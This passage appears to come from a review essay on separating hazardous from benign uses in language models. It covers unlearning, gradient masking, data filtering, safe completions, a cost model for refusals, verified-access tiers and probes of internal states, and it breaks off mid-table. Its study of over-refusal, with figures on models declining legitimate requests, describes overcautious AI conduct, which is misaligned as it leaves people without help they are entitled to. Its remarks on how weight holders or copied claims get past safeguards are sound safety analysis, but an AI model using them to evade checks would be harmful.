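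A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. The refusal rates from the open-ended test above give scores of 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training.

Runs with more correct answers in training scored higher on hazardous questions under the mark, and higher-scoring runs also refused more selectively. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.54 over 24 runs, after excluding one whose refusal rates fell outside set limits. With longer written answers, it was 0.68 over 15 runs.

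If this is right, it is a serious problem for unlearning and filtering, which are based on the assumption that a model is safer the less it knows about a hazard. A model that knows less may also be worse at telling hazardous questions from similar benign ones, in which case refusal training will make it refuse more legitimate requests.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The experiment randomised the correctness of the training answers, not what the model knew. A model trained on wrong answers under the mark may learn to give wrong answers there while still knowing the right ones, and contradictory training could make its refusals less selective for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The cleaner comparison is with the randomly assigned share of correct answers, which gave a correlation of 0.52 (p = 0.045) for the longer answers. A direct test would remove hazardous knowledge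 from models to different degrees, give them all the same refusal training and compare how selectively they refuse.

Token Inoculation also needs a provider that keeps the weights private and controls where the mark can appear. Typing the mark into a question did not help users get hazardous answers, as Qwen2.5-14B then refused slightly more hazardous questions than before. But Lee and colleagues' threat model excludes anyone who holds the weights. Such a person could insert the mark directly, and the model still contains all the hazardous knowledge. A model that anyone can download would need other safeguards that act on the weights.

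### Gradient routing

Another way to create a boundary is to decide where in the model hazardous knowledge will be stored, so that a developer can later delete that part. During training, each example produces a gradient, a set of numbers giving how much each parameter should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply a mask to the gradients so that chosen data change only chosen parts of the network. If a is the output of a layer and m is the mask, the layer passes on

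m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output is always a, so the prediction doesn't change. Where m is 1, the model learns from the example as usual, and where m is 0, it doesn't learn through that path.

They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units made the model much worse on all text, so they retrained it briefly on general web pages. They then trained it on two of WMDP's hazardous papers to see how easily the knowledge would return. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than the original on hazardous papers and 0.032 higher on ordinary pages. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation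 only lowered the first figure to 0.171, so the deletion had affected virology more widely than the chosen words.

Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Once some units specialise in a subject, they also help to predict related unlabelled text, so training is less likely to produce the same knowledge elsewhere in the model. In a simpler test, the team routed the token "California" to a single position in the internal states, and tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

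Absorption is gradient routing's main advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove the ability to tell stories about forests from a small model trained on children's stories. Gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did whenever some of the forest stories lacked labels, but it also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text was routed. They accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off more efficient.

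### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's fellows programme, introduced a stricter version that reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject. In the main experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved parameters. For text labelled as harmless, the method temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

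The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered text. One filter removed only the biology articles, and the other also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows, as a percentage, how much less computing an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. A high figure means successful removal in biology but damage in other subjects.

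| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Biology filtered out | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Biology and related sciences filtered out | 96 | 67 | −15 |

The negative figures are there because the filtered models used the saved computing to learn other subjects. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that masking removed the most biology while keeping much more of the related sciences than the broad filter. But the narrow filter looks at least as good in this table, because it removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical in a case like this one, but argue that large models can learn from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses.

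Their case for masking therefore depends on how well it works when some labels are missing. They tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. When 20 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000. This leakage fell as models grew, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

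Masking was also harder to undo than unlearning. In the Wikipedia test, the masked model regained the original performance after 350 steps of retraining on biology, compared with 50 for the model unlearned with RMU and 325 to 350 for the filtered models. But all the models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the evidence shows how well they predict text, not whether they could help anyone do harm.

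Zeroing the reserved parameters gives a safe model, and leaving them in place should give a knowledgeable one for approved users. In the standard setup, so few parameters had learned biology that the second model did only as well on the subject as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute. Looser masking raised this figure to 70 per cent, and zeroing the reserved parameters still removed most of the biology.

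Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module to each layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where E_i is a module and m_i is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if not. The core module is always on. Text from a subject always trains its own module and sometimes the core too, while general text trains the core. A provider can then switch modules on for each user. Five combinations cost about a fifth as much to train as five filtered models.

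Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave results close to those of a model that had never seen the subject, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened with size. The first experiment, on children's stories, shows that some removals achieve little. On one story topic, a filtered model that had never seen the topic did as well as the ordinary model had after 65 per cent of its training. The modular model, with that topic's module switched off, did as well as the ordinary model had after 61 per cent. Both models had apparently learned most of what they needed from other stories. Children's stories overlap more than scientific fields do, but the same thing could happen with a hazardous procedure made of ordinary steps.

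### Filtering the training text

The simplest way to keep hazardous knowledge separate is to leave it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract key terms from WMDP's 24,453 hazardous biology papers, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Its strong filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

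The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This is a much stronger result than Token Inoculation can offer for open weights. But the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if it was supplied with the question. Adding rerouting blocked this, although no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. The developers point out that the ability to use supplied passages could be useful in a closed model, because the provider could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use material.

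They found no loss of general ability, but their test of benign biology covered only high-school and college questions. They left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. This is a reasonable check for accidental damage, but it doesn't measure the loss in virology, where legitimate users would lose most. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier had 44 per cent precision when set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

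Finer filtering reduces this waste. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the related subject to keep. For the same loss in medicine, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in the other subjects tested.

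Their results also bear on whether a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse well. Models that had never learned medicine responded better to refusal training on medical questions than an unfiltered model did, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of Lee and colleagues' experiment. The two results may still be compatible, because a model can recognise a medical question from its vocabulary alone. Lee and colleagues asked models to separate two kinds of virology question, which probably requires knowing more about the answers.

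*Deep Ignorance* offers a different way to reconcile such findings. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models harder to align, apparently because a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. The paper suggests that this may apply to tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply, but not to precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text. Token Inoculation is hard to place in this distinction because it concerns a tendency to refuse that seems to depend on facts.

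### What the labels mark

All of these methods depend on someone labelling hazardous text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's training data. Filtering it out reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to a random baseline, and preserved beneficial capabilities. The other labels in this section mostly identify the subject of a text. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic categories, and Roland and colleagues relied largely on the archives and categories their papers came from, so neither set of labels distinguishes vaccine research from weapons research.

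Gradient routing and masking tolerate missing labels, but this does not help when people disagree about which text is hazardous. Absorption might even make the problem worse, because if routing "California" also captures "Oregon", routing dangerous virology may also capture closely related benign virology.

Token Inoculation labels single sentences, but its labels are still crude. One marked paper discusses inherited immune disorders and the Epstein–Barr virus, which infects most people. The score marked a sentence listing the immune cells that control the infection, but not the neighbouring sentences about patients. The marked sentence contains nothing hazardous, but it reads more like laboratory work than clinical writing. The threshold that worked best marked 40.5 per cent of sentences when the test used multiple-choice questions and about 64.5 per cent when it used open-ended ones.

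For cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues used keywords for practical and non-practical text. They had to add benign security material because the model otherwise tended to refuse too much. The practical list includes common web vulnerabilities, debugging tools and fuzzing. The score would probably mark much of both login tutorials.

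## The view that harm depends on purposes the model cannot see

The methods described so far all depend on a difference in the text, between two requests, two answers or two sets of training documents. But a web developer and a criminal can ask for the same login tutorial in exactly the same words. A model computes its internal states from the text, so both requests produce the same states. A probe gives both the same score, and steering or rerouting affects both answers in the same way. On this view, the criminal's exchange is harmful only because of what the criminal does afterwards, so no intervention on internal states can block it without also blocking the developer's.

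Schwarz's formula expresses the same idea by making harm depend jointly on the text, the intent behind it and the context of use. How much this matters in practice depends on how many senders are malicious and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The argument from identical requests

Suppose many people send the same request x, with the same earlier conversation and the same instructions from the provider. The internal state at any layer and token is a function of this input, h = f(x). A method that uses only internal states therefore makes the decision d = g(f(x)), which does not depend on who sent the request. If the method involves chance, its decisions may vary, but every sender faces the same odds.

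Let p be the share of senders who are malicious, H the average cost of helping one of them, and B the average cost of refusing a benign sender. H counts only harm that a refusal would have prevented, so it is small if the sender could easily find the same answer elsewhere. If correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost per request is

cost of helping everyone = pH

cost of refusing everyone = (1 − p)B

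Refusing is better only if pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as H/B > (1 − p)/p.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 identical requests come from malicious senders. Helping everyone causes 10H of harm, and refusing everyone loses 990B of benefit, so refusing is better only if H is more than 99 times B. Refusing can therefore be the wrong policy even when some senders are certainly malicious, and helping can be wrong even when 99 per cent of senders are honest. A provider would struggle to measure H, B or the share of malicious senders for a real request.

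Refusing some of the requests at random doesn't improve matters. If H is 50 times B, helping everyone costs 500B, refusing everyone costs 990B, and refusing half of the requests costs 745B on average. A mixture always falls between the two pure policies, so the lowest possible average cost per request is

min(pH, (1 − p)B)

This is a floor for any method that uses only the request to choose between helping and refusing. A more accurate probe or a more capable model can't get below it, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to do better. For a service that receives many requests, the floor is the average of this quantity over all of them, with p, H and B varying by request.

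### What the floor leaves open

The argument applies to requests that match word for word, including everything that came before them. Most requests differ, and the differences are often evidence of purpose. When someone asks how to break into a former partner's account, for example, p is close to 1. A good probe could therefore be very useful for estimating from a request's text how likely it is to come from a malicious sender, though it could not detect the intent of any particular sender.

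Context stops helping when malicious senders copy it. Suppose all 990 benign senders mention that they are testing their own company's login page, and none of the 10 malicious senders does. A model could then refuse the 10 and make no mistakes. If the 10 add the same sentence, all 1,000 requests are identical again. In practice, some malicious people are careless or don't know what to claim, so refusing openly harmful requests still prevents some harm, though less once people learn which claims work.

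The floor also depends on what the provider adds to the input. In Token Inoculation, for example, the provider can insert a mark that users cannot usefully imitate. If it inserts the mark only for approved researchers, a researcher and another user can type the same words but give the model different inputs, so the internal states can differ. The argument doesn't apply to that case, although somebody still has to decide who receives the mark.

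A third gap is that the calculation allows only full help or refusal. Suppose a partial answer leaves a fraction a of the harm and costs benign users a fraction b of what a refusal would cost them. Its average cost is

p·aH + (1 − p)·bB

If H is exactly 99 times B in the example of 1,000 requests, helping everyone and refusing everyone each result in a total loss of 990B. A partial answer that leaves 10 per cent of the harm and deprives benign users of 20 per cent of B reduces the loss to 99B + 198B = 297B. But if benign users need the same detail that does the damage, removing 90 per cent of the harm may also deprive them of 90 per cent of B. The loss is then 99B + 891B = 990B, the same as before. When H is 99 times B, a partial answer reduces the loss only if a + b is less than 1.

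So a provider that can't tell the senders apart may still do well by giving them all the same carefully limited answer. Whether this works depends on the content and how much of it both kinds of sender need.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI has used this approach since GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues call it safe-completion training, and it has two stages. First, they show a reasoning model each prompt with the relevant safety policy. The model chooses between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy text, so it has to learn the policy from the examples.

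The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering something safe that serves the user's wider aims. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general one scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Their rewards are 0.2 and 0.5, so training favours the general answer.

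OpenAI also changed the rule that the safety score is used to enforce. Its earlier policy on wrongdoing was based on whether the user sought instructions or advice for it. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier, for example by giving a procedure or solving a practical problem. The model should still refuse if the user states a plan to do harm.

One example is the pyrotechnics prompt that o3 answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to professional fireworks standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a calculation template with no numbers in it. A licensed technician could fill in the template but would have got more from o3. The approach gives benign users more help than a flat refusal would, but less than a full answer.

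Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two pairs of models. They trained the first pair to match, except that one model was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. For each pair, three to five people judged the answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a sample of 2,000. The table gives the percentage of answers they rated safe and the percentage of comparisons in which they found each model's answer more helpful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

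| Model | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in much more than their safety training. In the matched pair, safe completions made the answers much more helpful with no loss of safety, so a + b in the calculation above seems to be below 1 for many of the safety-related prompts that people send to ChatGPT.

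An automated comparison on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts gave similar results. For dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. The matched model with safe completions was also safer on dual-use prompts than its counterpart, but slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue that its extra failures on the malicious prompts were probably less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have done moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The matched models were equally safe on these prompts, and safe completions raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale.

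The automated grader for helpfulness gave a flat refusal 1 out of 4 and an answer containing only safety advice 2, so a model could gain a point by explaining itself without doing any more of the task. This may explain much of the largest gain in the matched comparison, which was more than a point on malicious prompts. The human reviewers were experienced in office and research work but were not the specialists who had asked the questions, so they could judge whether an answer looked useful, but probably not whether it left out a detail that a virologist needed. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, although it did not show the human reviewers its policy.

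Answers that are harmless individually can together serve a harmful end, and scoring each answer separately would miss this.

Later researchers have tried to produce similar answers by steering instead of training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that moves a model's internal states towards directions associated with safe content in each category of harm. ALTSTEER keeps the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing, and steers the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This kind of steering uses the internal states to control what the answer contains, not to find the sender's purpose, so the argument from identical requests does not rule it out.

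### Whether models weigh the reasons users give

Safe completions make the sender's purpose less important, but people often explain why they want something, and a good explanation could justify a fuller answer. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models consider such reasons when asked to help break rules.

The researchers used a language model to write 1,290 messages in which a user describes a situation and asks how to get round a rule. In most of them the rule doesn't deserve compliance. For example, the body that imposed it may have no authority, or a landlord's policy may discriminate against families. In other cases the rule is sound but someone applies it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. The control messages concern fair rules from legitimate authorities. The researchers sent every message to 18 configurations of models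 from seven families, all current in early 2026, and used another model to classify the responses.

The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of the cases with a bad rule and 4.2 per cent of those with a good one. In the other 75.4 per cent of bad-rule cases, they either refused or offered only sympathy or general information that left the user unable to do what they asked. The models were therefore somewhat sensitive to whether a rule deserved compliance, but they usually declined to help either way.

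Dual-use knowledge explains part of this. An automated check found that 57.4 per cent of the bad-rule cases called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as knowledge of weapons or hacking. The models still declined in 59.6 per cent of the other cases. These figures imply that they declined in about 87 per cent of the dual-use cases. The user's reasons also made less difference in the dual-use cases, where models helped with bad rules more often than with good ones by only 9.2 percentage points, compared with 33.3 points in the ordinary cases.

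The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5 per cent of the bad-rule cases, but this seems to have had little effect on whether they helped. The published percentages imply that models helped about 26 per cent of the time when they discussed the question and about 23 per cent when they did not. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are largely disconnected from their ability to reason about rules. The comparison of help rates is rough, because it mixes different models and cases, and human reviewers found fewer real discussions than the automated grader did.

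Differences between models suggest that refusing less often would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped in 58 per cent of the bad-rule cases, more than any other model, but also in 33.5 per cent of the cases with a good rule. Five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped in only 7.7 to 10.8 per cent of the bad-rule cases, and extended reasoning made almost no difference to the full-size model. Claude and Gemini models did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, but no model both helped often against bad rules and rarely helped against good ones.

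An obvious objection is that users can lie. Pattison and colleagues wrote the cases so that a careful reader could tell from the message alone that the rule was bad, and they kept only clear injustices. A deployed model has only the user's account of the situation. If it helped everyone who claimed that their landlord was discriminating or that their employer had authorised a test, anyone could get help by making the same claim.

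The inequality from the first argument gives some idea of how strong this objection is. Rearranged, it says that refusing is better only if

p > B/(B + H)

where p is now the share of people giving a particular reason who are lying with harmful intent. If helping a liar does about as much damage as refusing an honest person, the model should refuse only if more than half of them are lying. If it does 99 times as much damage, the model should refuse if more than 1 in 100 are. The objection is therefore strong for a request to write an exploit and weak for most requests about unfair housing or workplace rules. It probably justifies many of the refusals in the dual-use cases, but it is hard to see how it could justify refusing most of the others.

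Developers also treat accepting such claims as a risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, and mentions this alongside a greater willingness to cooperate with misuse. A model that accepts what people say about themselves is more useful to honest testers but easier to deceive.

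### Deciding who gets access

A provider can check a user's claims outside the conversation. Alongside unlearning, Li and colleagues suggested a form of this called structured access, in which only approved users get the unrestricted model. The provider would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules.

Verification splits one group of senders into two with different values of p. Suppose that, of the 1,000 senders in the earlier example, checks approve 500 benign people and mistakenly approve 1 malicious person. This leaves 490 benign and 9 malicious senders without approval. If H is again 99 times B, helping the approved group does 99B of harm and refusing everyone else loses 490B of benefit. The total loss is 589B, compared with 990B for treating all 1,000 alike. Most of the remaining loss falls on benign people who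 did not get approval. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the cost of the checks.

Anthropic adopted a version of this in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public could use Fable 5, which passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September and also have the same weights as each other.

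The safeguards on Fable 5.1 make limited use of the model's internal states. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, using the probe's output as one input. Anthropic designed this system to block dual-use activities as well as plainly offensive ones. The probe first has to detect the subject of a conversation, which is much easier than detecting its purpose. Anthropic decides who may do the blocked work by approving users, not by reading the model's internal states.

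On most platforms, blocked cybersecurity requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as well as that model on hacking tests. Without safeguards, the same weights are far more capable. Mythos 5.1 developed a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials using known flaws in an older version of Firefox, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the two models, draws the line between finding flaws in source code and exploiting them. Any user may now look for flaws in source code, but requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to weaker models. Anthropic estimated that users of its coding tool would see about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session than under the earlier safeguards. It also reported that its biology safeguards interrupted benign questions about elementary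 biology and medicine 85 per cent less often than at Fable 5's launch, though requests about research and development in the life sciences still go to other models. The company admits that its cybersecurity safeguards will continue to block some benign work. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about its programme for infrastructure providers and other selected organisations, says that it is hard to build safeguards that are both strong and precise because cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses.

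People can apply for approval if the safeguards block their work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026, when the company replaced it with three.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and prioritising flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
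| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. For the higher tiers, they also need evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An organisation's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

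OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and two tiers of access, which it introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised testing.

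When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure. The public version could review code for security but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's behaviour.

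The rules OpenAI has since published are stricter than that plan suggested. Astra's standard safeguards still apply to users with Blue approval alone, who get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval. The later GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval for the request itself, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires its own further approval. Individuals can't currently apply for Red.

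A provider that approves a person or an organisation still doesn't know the purpose of each request. An approved tester, or someone who steals the tester's login, can still target a system without permission. OpenAI's policy forbids dual-use activity that has a malicious purpose or goes beyond what a system's owner has authorised. The model can't check either condition from the request, so the provider has to rely on contracts, monitoring and the threat of withdrawing access. This is presumably why Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data, and why it insists on security measures such as replacing access keys at least every seven days.

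The checks also exclude some honest people. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States. To qualify for Red Team Access, a testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Independent researchers can't get that tier, however legitimate their work. For these people, B is as high as before. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't use the system, because nobody controls who runs the model.

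Verified access works best for professions with employers, certificates and public registries. Many of the people in Pattison and colleagues' cases have nothing comparable. One is a journalist trying to get around an authoritarian government's censorship, who could not realistically ask that government to confirm that the request is legitimate.

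## Whether internal states separate two uses of the same concept

Two requests can share a concept but differ in wording, as most dual-use requests do. Rerouting, unlearning and probes can treat such requests differently only if the model's internal states differ between the two uses. Those states may differ even when both uses draw on the same facts, as the login tutorials do, because a state also reflects the text that came before it. To show that a method has nothing distinct to target, skeptics would therefore have to show that the context is the same too.

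### Different texts give different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at their last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (a strict form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because for any two prompts some choice of parameters gives them different states. A model with randomly initialized parameters therefore has zero probability of giving both prompts the same state, and ordinary training preserves this property. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

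Suppose both tutorials contain the same sentence about capping failed logins, after different introductions. The model's internal states at that sentence will differ, although the words and the fact are the same. They will match only if all the preceding text matches too, which is more likely in training data than in conversation. Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some of their harmful examples. Doing so here would also remove the words that distinguish the attackers' tutorial from the developers'. If both tutorials then open with the same paragraph, their states are identical up to the first word that differs.

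The proof is of limited help to a defender, since changing a single comma also changes the state. Nikolaou and colleagues could reconstruct a prompt exactly from the states of all its tokens at one layer, so those states contain anything a user writes about their purpose. But a simple probe may not find that information, and the model may not use it. A dual-use safeguard needs a difference between states that follows the purpose across many wordings and is large enough to act on.

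### What rerouting does with a state that is in both sets

When the target set and the retain set contain the same text, one loss pushes a state away from its original direction and the other holds it in place. The calculation below illustrates which loss has the stronger effect. It uses the losses and weights of Zou and colleagues, but they did not do this calculation.

Suppose a state h of length N occurs equally often in both sets, and training can move it without moving any other state. Let θ be the angle between h and the new state. For angles up to 90 degrees, the rerouting loss is cos θ. The retain loss is the distance between h and the new state, which for a given angle is smallest when the new state has length N cos θ. The distance is then N sin θ, so the lowest possible combined loss at that angle is

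L(θ) = c_s cos θ + c_r N sin θ

The second derivative of L is −L, which is negative, so the curve bulges upwards between 0 and 90 degrees and its lowest point must be at one end. L is c_s at 0 degrees, where the state is unchanged, and c_r N at 90 degrees. Turning the state past 90 degrees has no benefit, because the rerouting loss is already zero there.

The two costs are equal when 1 − t/2T = N·t/2T, which gives

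t/T = 2/(1 + N)

For N = 9 this is 0.2, or step 30 of the 150 that Zou and colleagues used for Llama-3. With their α of 10, the losses are as follows.

| Training step | Cost of leaving the state alone | Cost of rerouting it fully |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 150 | 5.0 | 45.0 |

Full rerouting is better before step 30, and leaving the state alone is better afterwards. Partial rerouting is never best, and at step 30, turning the state by 45 degrees gives a penalty of about 12.7, which is higher than either extreme.

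The step at which the better solution changes also depends on how often the state occurs in each set. If it occurs twice as often in the retain set, the change comes at 2/(1 + 2N), or about step 16. If it occurs a ninth as often in the retain set, rerouting remains the better solution until the end. A developer could therefore decide what happens to the sentence on failed logins by adding or deleting copies of it, without changing how useful it is to an attacker.

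Real training is more complicated than the formula, which lets the new state shrink almost to nothing as it approaches a right angle. If its length stayed at N, the change would come at 2/(1 + √2·N), which is 0.146 for N = 9. Training also moves in small steps, and the first small turn away from h raises the combined loss, so a state could stay where it is even when full rerouting would give a lower loss. On the other hand, all states pass through the same adapters, so changes that reroute other harmful text may move this one too. The calculation can't predict where a particular state will end up, but it shows that, when the two sets overlap, the result depends on the weights, the number of copies and the length of the state, and that nothing in the losses measures which use is harmful.

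### How close the two uses lie

The internal states for two uses of a concept more often differ but lie close together than overlap exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that models are most likely to refuse a harmless prompt when its states lie near those of harmful prompts. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, inside the model. The detector separated harmful prompts from routine UltraChat requests better than from the benign prompts in the JailbreakBench collection, many of which mention drugs or crime. The paper suggests this is probably because such prompts resemble harmful ones in topic and wording.

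*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones of the kind that models wrongly refuse. The probe separated the two groups better at layer 13 (AUC 0.858) than at layer 29 (AUC 0.678). Both scores are better than chance, but far from the near-perfect scores that probes reach when the harmless examples are everyday instructions.

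The decline is surprising on Ronchetti's account, in which two uses of the same knowledge diverge mainly in the later layers. It may occur because the model tends to refuse both kinds of prompt, and layers closer to the output represent that shared refusal. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are distinct signals. If so, the best place to look for a difference in use is the middle of the network, before the layers that represent the refusal. The figures are also more informative than the overlap in Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional plot, because the probe could use every dimension of the state.

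Training can widen the gap between two uses of the same concept. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts about the same event or institution that differ in what the user wants done. The benign prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Training on these pairs sharply reduced refusals of benign prompts near the boundary, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed high. A model can therefore learn to respond differently to two prompts on the same subject, at least when they call for different kinds of answer.

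In these studies, the harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording, subject or task as well as in purpose. A probe could succeed by using any of those differences, as Wang and colleagues' probes did with sentence patterns. A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret, because the internal states may encode purpose even if the probe learned to use some other difference.

### ConceptGuard

The ConceptGuard benchmark of Kale and Harris is a more direct test, because it pairs harmful and benign uses of each concept and applies unlearning to one half. They started from a public collection of harmful requests and GPT-3.5's answers to them. GPT-5 labelled each request with a concept, such as encryption or chemical synthesis. Two annotators then merged narrow labels and discarded unclear cases, which reduced the set from 6,732 examples to 2,583. For each harmful answer, GPT-5 wrote a benign question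 about the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. It also wrote a test question for every answer, meant to elicit a similar reply.

Kale and Harris fine-tuned four models on both halves until the models could reproduce much of the text, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Gradient ascent makes the harmful answers less probable while ordinary training continues on the benign ones. SimNPO also penalises the probability of harmful answers, but with a loss adapted from preference training. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own output probabilities with the weight of harmful tokens reduced. The fourth method was RMU. GPT-5.4 graded the models' answers for helpfulness and harmfulness.

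For two of the models, Kale and Harris also trained one version on only the benign half and another on the benign half plus refusals of all the harmful requests. The table shows each version's contextual separation (helpfulness minus harmfulness).

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
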